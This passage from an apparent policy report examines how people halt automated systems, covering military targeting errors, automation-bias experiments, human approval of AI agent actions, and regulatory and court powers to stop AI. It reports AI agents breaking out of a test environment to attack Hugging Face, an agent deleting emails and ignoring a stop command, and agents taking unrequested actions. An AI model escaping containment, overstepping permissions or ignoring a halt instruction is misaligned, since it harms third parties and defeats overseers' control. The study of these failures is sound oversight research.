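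An American strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021 shows how severe an excused error can be. Drone crews had followed a white Toyota for about eight hours, believing its driver was preparing a bomb attack for the Islamic State. He was an aid worker, and the strike killed him and nine other civilians, seven of them children. The US Air Force's inspector general blamed confirmation bias and poor communication, but called the strike an honest mistake and found no violation of the law of war. The video showed a child in the area about two minutes before the launch, but he said this would have been easy to miss at the time. The crews had both chosen the wrong target and underestimated the harm to people around it.

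Test results add to what a reasonable commander could know about an autonomous weapon. Suppose tests show that in heavy rain, a munition attacks the wrong vehicle once in 50 flights. A commander who has read the results can't call such an attack unforeseeable. If she hasn't read them, a court could ask why. An army that launches 1,000 of these munitions in heavy rain can expect about 20 wrong attacks, although nobody knows which flights will go wrong.

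It is unsettled whether such statistically predictable mistakes count as expected civilian harm under the rule of proportionality. Under the duty to take precautions, they should at least affect the choice of weapon. The commander could wait for the rain to stop or require an operator to approve each target.

### Doubt about who is a civilian

Additional Protocol I requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian if there is doubt about whether she is one. A similar presumption protects buildings that normally have a civilian purpose, such as houses and schools.

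Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires that a person be presumed a civilian in case of doubt. It doesn't specify how much doubt triggers the presumption, and neither Britain nor the United States gives a percentage. Britain declared on joining that the presumption applies only if substantial doubt remains after the commander has assessed the available information, and that it doesn't override a commander's duty to protect their troops. The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* for years rejected the idea that customary law included such a presumption. Its 2023 revision requires commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives.

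Software that picks targets needs a confidence cut-off. If a munition attacks whenever its confidence reaches 90 per cent, somebody has decided that the remaining doubt is acceptable. That person may be an engineer who set the figure a year earlier without knowing where the munition would be used. The score may also be misleading, because a system that reports 90 per cent confidence can be right only 60 per cent of the time.

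A commander can set a higher confidence cut-off near a town and a lower one at sea, where there are fewer civilians, but she should base each cut-off on how often the system has been right in similar surroundings. Without such figures, it is sensible to treat the system's confidence as a reason to look more closely.

### What weapons tests can prove

Directive 3000.09 aims to minimise the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to unintended attacks, but it sets no numerical limit on mistaken targets in the tests before fielding. The requirements for an individual weapon may include one, but governments often classify such figures.

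The number of trials limits what any pass mark could prove. If a weapon makes no mistakes in *n* independent trials, its true error rate is below roughly 3/*n* with 95 per cent confidence. Thirty perfect trials therefore show only that the rate is below about 10 per cent. Showing that it is below 1 per cent takes about 300 perfect trials, and showing that it is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000. Simulations can supply thousands of trials cheaply, but only for situations their designers thought to include.

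The trials also have to resemble the battlefield. Three hundred perfect runs in a desert would be weak evidence of how the weapon would perform in a port full of lorries, and an enemy will look for disguises that the testers never tried. Military testers should therefore report where the weapon succeeded and against which decoys, along with its overall score.

### When stopping is the better bet

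One formula can compare the value of stopping in both domains. Let *p* be the chance that acting is wrong, *H* the harm of wrongly acting and *M* the harm of wrongly stopping. Acting does harm if it is wrong, so its expected harm is *p* × *H*. Stopping does harm if the action would have been right, so its expected harm is (1 − *p*) × *M*. Stopping is better when *p* × *H* is larger than (1 − *p*) × *M*, which works out as:

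*p > M / (M + H)*

The numbers in the following examples are illustrative. Suppose a claims agent is about to pay 20,000 dollars to an account whose details changed that morning. If a thief changed them, paying costs the insurer 20,000 dollars (*H*). If the customer changed them, stopping the payment costs her 200 dollars in late fees (*M*). The agent should stop if the chance of theft is above 200/20,200, or about 1 per cent. At a 2 per cent chance, the expected cost is 400 dollars for paying and 196 dollars for stopping, so the agent should hold the payment even though it is almost certainly genuine.

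Suppose a ship's defence system is about to fire at an approaching aircraft. If the aircraft is attacking and the ship holds fire, 200 people on board die (*M*). If it is an airliner and the ship fires, 300 passengers die (*H*). Stopping the system is better when the chance that the aircraft is an airliner is above 200/500, or 40 per cent. If that chance is 30 per cent, firing leads to 90 expected deaths and holding fire leads to 140.

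The ship's threshold is much higher than the insurer's, even though its errors are far worse, because wrongly stopping does almost as much harm as wrongly acting. Reducing *M*, the harm from wrongly stopping, lowers the threshold. If decoys gave the ship an even chance of surviving an attack without firing, *M* would fall to 100 expected deaths and the threshold to 25 per cent. The insurer could reduce its own *M* by having staff ready to check held payments within an hour.

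The threshold limits *p*, the probability of error in each decision, not the share of decisions that turn out to be wrong. If the ship fires only when *p* is below 40 per cent, and *p* is usually far lower, far fewer than 40 per cent of its shots will be mistakes. For a chain, *p* must also include errors from earlier steps, so the payment's *p* may be far above the 1 per cent threshold even if the final step is flawless.

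In practice, *p* is the hardest number to obtain, because an operator who has mistaken an airliner for an attacker will probably also underestimate her chance of being wrong. The formula also omits the option of waiting ten seconds for a better look, which is often the best choice before the point of no return.

### Why the law doesn't reduce to this sum

The ship example counts a sailor and an airline passenger equally, but under the law of war sailors are generally lawful targets for the enemy, while passengers are protected civilians. A 30 per cent chance that the aircraft is an airliner is also a serious doubt about its status, which could make firing unlawful even though the formula favours it. Britain's declaration would make the case harder, because it preserves the commander's duty to protect her crew.

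Before comparing harms, the commander also has to verify the target, for instance by checking its radio signals and trying to contact the pilot. If she skips these steps and fires, she has failed to take the required precautions even if the aircraft turns out to be hostile. Proportionality is also hard to express in the formula because civilian deaths and military advantage have no common unit.

Civilian law has similar limits. A customer who receives a fully automated refusal may contest it under Article 22 of the GDPR even if the chance of error was 0.1 per cent. And an insurer can't defend unlawful discrimination by showing that it reduced the total cost of mistakes.

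The formula also leaves out who bears each loss. In the payment example, the insurer sets the threshold and bears the loss from theft, while the customer bears the loss from a needless delay. An insurer that cared only about its own money would set *M* at nearly zero and hold almost every payment that showed any sign of fraud.

### The Pentagon's counter-drone memorandum

In a memorandum signed on 28 September 2026, Defense Secretary Hegseth told Pentagon officials to give more weight to the harm of not acting. The memorandum is meant to speed up approvals of systems that jam or shoot down drones. Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* that officials who review such requests must treat delays as operational risks.

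The concern behind it is reasonable, because a base that lacks permission to turn on its jammer is as exposed as a base without one. Earlier in the year, DefenseScoop (2026) quoted an inspector general's finding that "a large percentage of installations" lacked operational approval to use counter-drone systems.

According to a Pentagon release in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer, officials must send the reasons for any denial to the task force that coordinates counter-drone work. If an authority hasn't acted within 30 days, the requester notifies the secretary's office. Legal reviews should generally take no more than ten days once reviewers have the necessary information. According to ExecutiveGov, officials must issue interim, conditional or time-limited approvals when tests indicate a low or manageable risk, and operators can use the system while others finish the longer paperwork.

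A corrected version of Hegseth's counter-drone guidance, dated 5 November, mainly changed who handles the legal reviews. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that officials must record a delay or denial as a "risk of inaction".

The memorandum concerns approvals. The Pentagon's release states that it doesn't change the rules on operational use or authorise anyone to break the law or compromise safety. The rules on use include a federal statute and December 2025 guidance that, according to the Pentagon's *C-UAS Policy in the U.S. Homeland*, gives commanders discretion to defend their airspace against drones. An operator who has a target in view therefore needs the same grounds to fire as before.

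Faster approvals could still affect how often mistakes happen, because more bases will have systems to use and some will get them before the full documentation is complete. *Defending the Homeland*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, reports that in February 2026 border officers at Fort Bliss in Texas fired a military laser at party balloons they had mistaken for cartel drones, and that nobody had coordinated the laser's use with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA temporarily closed the airspace around El Paso's airport. An estimate of *H* therefore has to include passing aircraft as well as whatever the laser hits.

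In November five departments, including the Pentagon, signed an agreement on counter-drone systems in the United States. The FAA will assess the safety risks of proposed systems and can restrict airspace if it thinks more protection is needed, according to DefenseScoop's *Agencies agree to counter unauthorized drones without compromising civilian safety* (2026). Restricting airspace keeps airliners away from a laser even if its operator mistakes a balloon for a drone, but the FAA has to know beforehand where the laser will be.

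## Do human supervisors stop systems in time?

Most of the rules described so far rely on a person to catch a system's mistakes, such as an overseer under the AI Act, a member of a Patriot crew or the employee who approves payments in Project Nemo. The evidence suggests that human supervisors catch some mistakes but miss many. The people operating the laser at Fort Bliss mistakenly fired it at party balloons. In three recent experiments with AI agents, participants let through about a quarter to three-fifths of the faults or forbidden actions, depending on the task and on what their screens showed. People also overrule correct decisions by machines.

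### Following bad advice and rejecting good advice

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports one of the largest experiments on automation bias in a military setting, with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Horowitz is the former Pentagon official quoted earlier on Directive 3000.09. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, an AI system or a human analyst then suggested an answer, which was right or wrong at random, and participants could change theirs. They did so 23 per cent of the time.

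People with a moderate amount of knowledge and experience of AI relied on it most. Their predicted chance of changing an answer after an AI suggestion was 25 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for those with the least knowledge and experience and 16 per cent for those with the most. These figures measure reliance rather than error, because some changes may have been correct. They raise the possibility that a short introduction to AI makes operators more trusting before longer experience makes them more careful, but the survey compared different people and didn't follow the same people over time.

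Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the task with 236 cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer, the public followed wrong AI advice in 9.0 per cent of all trials, including those in which the advice was right, and the cadets did so in 3.9 per cent. When the advice was wrong, the predicted rates were about 18 per cent for the public and 8 per cent for the cadets, after adjustment for differences such as age and skill at the task.

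The cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 per cent of trials, about as often as the public (45.1 per cent). Psychologists call this algorithm aversion, although some participants may simply have trusted what they saw. A supervisor who did the same would often halt a system that should have continued.

Military training may explain why the cadets followed bad advice less often, but the comparison can't prove it. The cadets took the survey in 2025, three years after the public did. They were volunteers earning a small course bonus, and nobody's life depended on the answers.

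In medicine, wrong advice has misled even specialists. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category for about 80 per cent of scans when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced radiologists, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent.

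Child-protection staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did better. They decide which hotline calls the county should investigate, using a program that scores the risk to the child. For a time, a technical fault made the program display some wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that staff were more likely to go against the program's recommendation when its score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval. One possible reason is that they had information the score didn't use, such as what the caller had just told them, whereas the radiologists had only the scan that the AI had supposedly read too.

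### Approving an agent's actions

An AI agent may ask its supervisor to make many decisions in a row. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment in which 113 Americans from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of e-mail and travel. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary and seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages.

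One group approved or refused every action. A second group decided only on the ten actions that an AI model referred to them. The third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

| Method | Unrequested actions blocked | Requests per person | Total time per person |
|---|---|---|---|
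| Deciding on every action | 59.6% | 18 | 142 seconds |
| Deciding on what a model refers | 53.9% | 10 | 120 seconds |
| Setting rules beforehand | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 seconds |

Even in the first group, an average of nearly three of the seven unrequested actions went ahead. Participants in all three groups still reported feeling in control.

The group that set rules did worst, mainly because participants left most of the decisions for later, choosing "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When the assistant then asked, they approved 67 per cent of the unrequested actions, compared with 40 per cent in the group that decided on everything. Having written rules may have made them feel protected, but the experiment can't establish this. The "never" rules did work, blocking 31 actions without anyone having to think about them again. A commander who sets limits for a munition in advance probably faces the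 same problem, since a limit that refers hard cases back to a busy operator only postpones the decision.

Participants may not have considered some of their approvals mistakes. In the first group, 88 per cent let the assistant ring the airport to confirm a flight, an unrequested action that few people would mind. Excluding that call, the group blocked 68 per cent of unrequested actions. Some participants also joined the third group after random assignment had ended, which slightly weakens the comparison between groups.

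A fault in finished work is harder to spot than an unwanted action. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people who knew some Python a coding agent and six small programming tasks. In two tasks, the agent's code contained a fault that the automatic checks didn't catch. The instructions had warned that these checks covered only basic functions.

Participants failed to fix the hidden fault in 43 of 71 cases, or 61 per cent. In 34 of those 43, they rated their confidence in the result at four or five out of five. Participants who frequently used AI agents did no better than those who rarely did, although skill at Python helped. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task when they found the fault and 5.8 minutes when they missed it. Asking staff how sure they are is therefore a poor way for a manager to find out whether they have checked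 an agent's work. The time they spent is a better clue, but longer checks use up some of the time the agent was supposed to save.

In all these experiments, the agent waited while people decided. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing outputs doesn't reliably catch an agent's errors, so people need to oversee it while it works. They would then have to find the same faults while the agent kept going, which is probably harder.

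### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

Outside the laboratory, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approve 93 per cent of its requests for permission, according to Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*. As with the claims handler who agreed with 98 per cent of fraud flags, the approval rate doesn't show whether users read the requests.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions and gives a fuller picture. New users let the agent work without asking for approval in about 20 per cent of sessions. Among users with around 750 sessions behind them, the share is over 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. (A turn is the work an agent does between two messages from its user.)

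These two trends are consistent. A user who approves every step can stop the agent by refusing, so she rarely needs to interrupt it. Once she switches approvals off, interrupting is her main way to stop it. She has moved from being "in the loop" to being "on the loop", and she may be watching more closely than someone who approves 50 steps an hour.

Fewer approvals can also result from better limits. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that approval requests fell by 84 per cent when Claude Code worked in a sandbox, an environment that restricts what the agent can reach. Users no longer have to approve routine steps because the sandbox, if set up correctly, contains the damage. Dhanorkar (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, found that developers also set limits before the work starts, plan it with the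 agent, watch it in progress and review the results, most of which a count of approvals does not capture.

Anthropic's figures don't prove that people get better at overseeing agents with experience, though. Experienced users may give the agent harder jobs, which go wrong more often, or interrupt only to add an instruction. The figures also don't show whether an interruption came before the damage.

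Some people approve every request because they are tired. Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar requests and skipping reviews under time pressure. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files and found weak human review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the request lacked an explanation of what the action would do.

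A supervisor's attempt to stop a system can also fail. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) classifies 42 incidents in which people failed to regain control, and in 17 of them the interaction continued even after the user tried to intervene or interrupt. Yan describes a safety researcher who had told an agent to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages from her inbox and didn't stop when she told it to. By her account, she had to run to the computer hosting it. Ending the program works whatever the model does because, unlike a typed "stop", it doesn't rely on the model to interpret an instruction.

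### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

On 23 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet that was returning to base, killing both men on board. According to the inquiry findings that Britain's Ministry of Defence published the following year, the battery's software had classified the descending jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, because its criteria for such missiles were very broad. The crew, who had about a minute to decide, checked for the electronic signal that identifies friendly aircraft, received none, and fired.

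The inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed. But their training had emphasised fast reactions and trust in the system, and hadn't taught them to recognise false alarms. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they couldn't see the wider air traffic. The human in the loop therefore had little information besides the software's mistaken classification.

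On 2 April a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot. According to Scharre's book *Army of None*, nobody had meant to fire. The system had misidentified the jet as a ballistic missile, and an officer ordered the crew to ready the launchers. The battery was in auto-fire mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready.

In 2005, the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon panel, reviewed the Patriot's performance. It reported that the batteries had engaged nine enemy missiles during a war in which coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. Those flights gave the radars millions of chances to mistake a friendly aircraft for a threat, so even a very rare error was likely. The board found that the Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks, but recommended giving operators more involvement and control.

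More human control wouldn't prevent every accident of this kind. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues call this algorithm aversion because, in their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and the crew rejected its output. The US Navy's inquiry supports a somewhat narrower claim, that the system's data correctly showed the aircraft climbing while crew members under stress reported that it was descending towards the ship.

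### Lavender and the disputed 20 seconds

In April 2024 two Israeli news outlets, +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that the Israeli army had used a program called Lavender to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. They cited six unnamed intelligence officers. One officer said he had spent about 20 seconds on each target, and the main check was reportedly that the person was male. The officers also said the army knew from a sample of several hundred names that about 10 per cent of the program's selections were wrong.

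If the reviews worked like this, they could catch very few errors. Checking a target's sex exposes a mistake when the program has marked a woman, but not when it has marked a male civilian who shares a militant's name or now uses the militant's old phone. If 10 per cent of 37,000 people were marked wrongly, that would be 3,700 people, although the reporting doesn't establish how many of them the army attacked.

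The Israeli military denied this account. It said that it doesn't use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether somebody is one, that the tool is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues, citing a later Washington Post article, also think the claim that operators had only seconds was probably incorrect. In their view, the army's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence its commanders accepted.

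On that reading, the problem lies with whoever chose the threshold rather than with the reviewer. An officer under orders to accept thin evidence may approve the same wrong target even after spending ten minutes on a name. Outsiders can't settle the dispute about time without the army's records of its reviews.

No published investigation has established that AI played any part in the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, although Kahn and colleagues cite reports that US forces used the Maven Smart System, a targeting program, extensively during the war with Iran.

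### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. On 26 August, OpenAI published its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, and the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research published a separate analysis. OpenAI had requested that analysis and limited it to 7–13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). METR and Redwood found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, although the agents were supposed to be isolated from each other.

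| Date in 2026 | Stage | Event |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks earlier | Missed warnings | OpenAI misses or fails to act on signs that its models are breaking out of test environments |
| 11–13 July | Start | Agents attack Hugging Face |
| By 16 July | Detection | Hugging Face has noticed the attack and discloses it |
| 20 July | Attribution | OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible |
| From 20 July | Containment | OpenAI moves to contain the agents |

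The first row comes from Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The programmer Simon Willison, citing a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference, adds in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) that the company discovered it was responsible when it asked for its credentials to be revoked and learned that they already had been.

Nine days passed between the start of the attack and its attribution, and the attack was over for the last seven. OpenAI had the authority, and presumably the means, to stop its own tests, but it didn't know about the attack. Hugging Face knew about the attack and could block access to its own systems, but it couldn't shut down the agents. A faster stop command would have made no difference, because nearly all of the delay came before anyone at OpenAI had a reason to use it.

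### Which part of the halt right failed?

The table sorts these cases by whether people lacked the authority, the means or the opportunity to stop the system.

| Case | What people could do | Main failure |
|---|---|---|
| Tornado, 2003 | The crew could hold fire | Opportunity: about a minute, with little information beyond the software's |
| F/A-18, 2003 | Officers could keep the launchers on standby | Opportunity: they apparently didn't realise that readying the launchers would fire them |
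| Iranian airliner, 1988 | The crew could hold fire and had correct data | Arguably none: the crew misread the data under stress |
| Lavender, as reported | Officers could reject a name | Opportunity, if reviews really took 20 seconds |
| Deleted e-mails | The owner could tell the agent to stop | Means: the command didn't work |
| Hugging Face, 2026 | OpenAI could end the tests | Opportunity: it didn't know about the attack for days |

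A lack of authority was not the main problem in any of these cases, though Knight Capital came closest, since its technicians had no instruction to disconnect the router. Yet laws and policies mostly provide authority. A city could name an overseer, as the AI Act requires, who is allowed to stop the system but, like the crew that shot down the Tornado, has no good way of knowing when she should.

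These cases are not a representative sample, since accidents attract inquiries and successful halts rarely make the news. Inquiries may also overlook problems of authority, because a junior analyst who noticed something wrong but didn't dare to object has little reason to tell anyone afterwards.

A longer delay before each action would have helped the Patriot crew much more than OpenAI. OpenAI had days to intervene but needed an alert that reached the right person.

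### Can training, lighter workloads and better displays help?

Defenders of human review can reply that many of these supervisors were badly trained, had too much to check or were looking at a poor display. An organisation can improve all three.

The cadets' results and the British inquiry's finding that the Patriot crew hadn't learned to recognise false alarms offer some support for training. Feedback may help too. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 28 per cent of hidden faults in the first round and 51 per cent in the second, after seeing their results. Practice may account for part of the improvement.

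The effect of a single warning seemed to fade quickly. Participants who had just seen the agent visibly fail fixed the hidden fault in the next task in 12 of 24 cases. If a faultless task came in between, they fixed it in only one of 11. These samples are small, but an insurer should probably slip known faults into its reviewers' work every day instead of relying on a yearly course.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that, because reviewers tire, sending a reviewer every action can be less safe than sending her fewer. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions a day, four of which are harmful. A reviewer who sees all 200 might catch 40 per cent of the harmful ones, or 1.6 a day on average. Now suppose software sends her only the 40 it rates riskiest, including three of the harmful ones. If she is more alert and catches 80 per cent of those three, she stops 2.4 a day on average, although the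 fourth always gets through because she never sees it.

Claude Code has an "auto mode" based on a similar idea, in which software reviews actions so that the user has to approve fewer. Willison considers this better than constantly asking people for approval, but notes that it would still have failed to prevent the action in 11 per cent of cases.

The second group in Yan's experiment tested this approach under favourable conditions. The model referred all seven unrequested actions to participants and spared them eight harmless ones. Participants still approved 46 per cent of the unrequested actions, slightly more than the group that saw everything. Eighteen requests in a couple of minutes are probably too few to tire anyone, so the result is weak evidence about an eight-hour shift. But a lighter workload won't help much if people see nothing wrong with the actions they review.

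Workload also depends on staffing. Kahn and colleagues report that an American army corps using Maven needed 20 people to match a targeting cell of more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Those 20 may have enough time to check each target properly if the software mainly replaced clerical work, but if it replaced the checking, each person is now responsible for about 100 times as much output.

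*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence on displays. In the study, 80 volunteers were asked to approve or refuse an agent's requests, half of which broke a restriction the user had set. In one scenario, the agent wanted to send a file to an approved auditor. The request looked harmless, but the agent had built the file from raw invoice data, and the user had allowed it to send only totals.

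Participants approved 55.0 per cent of the forbidden actions when the screen showed an ordinary request. They approved 32.5 per cent when it also showed the user's restriction and a full log of the agent's earlier steps. A third display organised the same facts around the combined consequence of those steps, and approvals fell to 24.2 per cent, though this further drop may be due to chance. When the violation depended on a link across several steps, participants approved seven of 30 requests with the second display and the same number with the third.

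The consequence display gave participants better information but slowed their decisions, which took a median of 33 seconds compared with 16 for the ordinary request. Participants also approved slightly fewer of the legitimate requests with the display, 86 per cent compared with 92.

A clearer display can also make people too confident. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, redesigned the record an agent shows of its work. Their 12 participants found errors faster, but overall accuracy hardly changed. When they missed an error, they were more confident than before that the agent was right.

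Hossain and colleagues also let the software behind their display block actions on its own. In a separate test without volunteers, this cut the share of forbidden effects that one agent carried out from 43.3 to 5.0 per cent. The software needs a clear statement of what the user forbids and a complete record of the agent's steps. A company processing invoices can provide both more easily than an army on a battlefield.

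The Patriot crew in March 2003 had a minute, so they would have had time to read a display that takes 33 seconds. In the earlier example of 20 drones reaching a base within a minute, an operator could read it only once.

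## Who can stop a system when its operator does not?

Hugging Face couldn't shut down the agents attacking it, because OpenAI was running them. Anyone harmed by somebody else's AI system has the same problem. If the operator can't or won't stop the system, the main alternatives are a regulator, a court and the system's supplier.

Suppose it is 2028, when the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems will apply. A faulty feed of storm data makes the city's agent refuse emergency food grants to people who qualify, and the city leaves the agent running.

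| Outsider | What it could stop | How fast | What it would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| National AI authority | The agent, throughout the country | Usually weeks, faster in an emergency | Usually an evaluation showing that the agent breaks the Act |
| European Commission | The general-purpose model inside the agent, throughout the EU | Probably months | Grounds for thinking this "necessary and appropriate" |
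| Court | One refusal, or the city's use of the agent | Days for an interim order, often years for a final judgment | A breach of the law, shown by somebody entitled to sue |
| Supplier | Any run, or all use, if the agent runs on its servers | Minutes | A reason its contract allows |

Only the supplier could realistically interrupt a batch of applications that afternoon.

### Withdrawals and recalls under the AI Act

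Every EU country has market surveillance authorities, which check that products on sale meet EU rules. Under Article 79 of the AI Act, an authority that has sufficient reason to think an AI system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights must evaluate it. If the system breaks the Act, the authority orders the company or the user to correct, withdraw or recall it within at most 15 working days. If that doesn't happen, the authority can ban the system in its own country. Unless another country or the Commission objects within three months, the rest of the EU has to restrict it too.

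Withdrawal only stops further supply, so it wouldn't affect an agent the city already had. Recall covers systems in use, and the Act defines it to include disabling them.

The authority may also learn of the problem late. Suppliers of high-risk systems will have to report most serious incidents within 15 days of becoming aware of them, and the authority must act within seven days of the report. If the agent wrongly refused 50 households a day and both the supplier and the authority used the full time allowed, 1,100 households would go without a grant before the authority had to act.

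Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, and request that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall it. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. But recalling a model to stop one bad grant agent would also disable hospital and school software built on it.

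No order under the Act to withdraw or recall an AI system or model seems to have become public by early December 2026. Because the high-risk duties have been postponed, national authorities can so far enforce little beyond the Act's bans, such as the one on social scoring, and some transparency rules.

The nearest European precedent comes from data protection law. On 30 March 2023, ten days after a fault at OpenAI exposed some users' data, Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing the data of people in Italy. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there and restored it four weeks later, after making changes. The authority objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for using people's data in training and didn't check users' ages. It could act so quickly largely because it didn't have to prove that anyone had come to harm.

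### What an American vehicle recall stops

NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, can order a recall if a vehicle has a defect that poses an unreasonable risk to safety, but it must be able to prove this in court if the manufacturer fights the order. Most manufacturers recall their vehicles before NHTSA orders them to.

NHTSA has used this power over driving software several times, including with Cruise. The largest case concerned Tesla's Autopilot, a level 2 system. NHTSA opened an investigation in August 2021, after Teslas hit emergency vehicles parked at the roadside. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars because the system didn't do enough to keep drivers attentive. The remedy was a software update that added more warnings, so drivers could keep using Autopilot throughout. Four months later NHTSA opened another inquiry into whether the update had worked.

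A recall gets a product repaired but doesn't necessarily stop people from using it in the meantime. California's suspension of Cruise's permits was much faster, because a company that needs a permit has to show that it may operate.

### Stopping an algorithm in court

Courts have stopped public bodies from using software. In February 2020 a court in The Hague struck down the legislation behind SyRI, a Dutch system that combined government records to flag people who might be committing benefit fraud. Campaign groups had sued almost two years earlier. The government had refused to disclose how SyRI calculated risk, and the judges held that the law lacked the transparency and safeguards to justify its intrusion on privacy.

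The secrecy counted against the government in that case. The claimants didn't have to find the error in a model they had never seen, because the court could object that no outsider could check it. In military cases, secrecy usually favors the government.

### Weapons reviews under Article 36

No international regulator can order a weapon out of service. The closest thing to a product check is Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, which requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The United States, which hasn't joined the treaty, reviews weapons under its own policy.

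The reviewers are usually defence ministry lawyers, who can see classified test results that courts and campaigners will not get. They can advise against a weapon or attach conditions to its use. For example, they might approve the munition described earlier, which mistakes 1 per cent of lorries for radar trucks, for use on an empty coastal road but not on the outskirts of a town.

But these reviewers work for the state that wants the weapon. The treaty doesn't require states to publish their reviews, and only a minority are known to conduct them regularly, so outsiders can't count how many weapons the reviewers have stopped. A review also covers only the version of the software that the lawyers examined, and a retrained model may behave differently. The data fusion agent that counts trucks isn't obviously a weapon, although a state could reasonably treat it as part of a "means or method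 of warfare".

### Investigations and courts in wartime

Armed forces also investigate their own accidents. Investigators can often get the logs, the video and the crew's testimony, and their findings can lead commanders to withdraw a weapon or change how troops use it. But the findings usually come too late to prevent the next accident. A Patriot battery shot down the American F/A-18 ten days after the British Tornado was shot down, and Britain published its findings on the Tornado a year later.

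A court is even less likely to intervene before an attack. In August 2010 Nasser al-Aulaqi asked an American court to stop the government from killing his son Anwar, an American citizen in Yemen whom officials accused of leading al-Qaeda operations. The judge dismissed the case that December because the father had no standing to sue for his son and the decision whether to kill Anwar belonged to the elected branches. The government had also argued that the case would expose state secrets, but the judge did not rule on that argument. A drone strike killed Anwar in September 2011.

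The father of an American citizen couldn't get a hearing even though the citizen was a named target. A Yemeni shopkeeper who fears an autonomous munition therefore has very little chance of getting one, since she couldn't show that the software was likely to select her.

The International Court of Justice can order a state to halt military operations, but it has no forces to carry out its orders and hears only disputes between states that have accepted its jurisdiction. In March 2022, 18 days after Ukraine applied, it ordered Russia to suspend its military operations in Ukraine. The order was formally far broader than any a regulator could issue, but Russia ignored it.

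### Anthropic's two limits

The remaining party is the supplier, which in some civilian cases can act faster than anybody else. When Anthropic discovered the state-linked cyberattack that Oktenli describes, it could ban the attackers' accounts because they were using Claude on a service it controlled. It did so over about ten days, as it identified them. Military customers, however, often run a model on systems the supplier can't reach. In 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon disputed whether a supplier should have any say there.

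According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Despite these terms, the Pentagon granted Anthropic a top-secret clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to 200 million dollars.

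That autumn the Pentagon asked for a new contract allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude couldn't yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI made surveillance possible on a scale existing law wasn't written for. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include similar wording.

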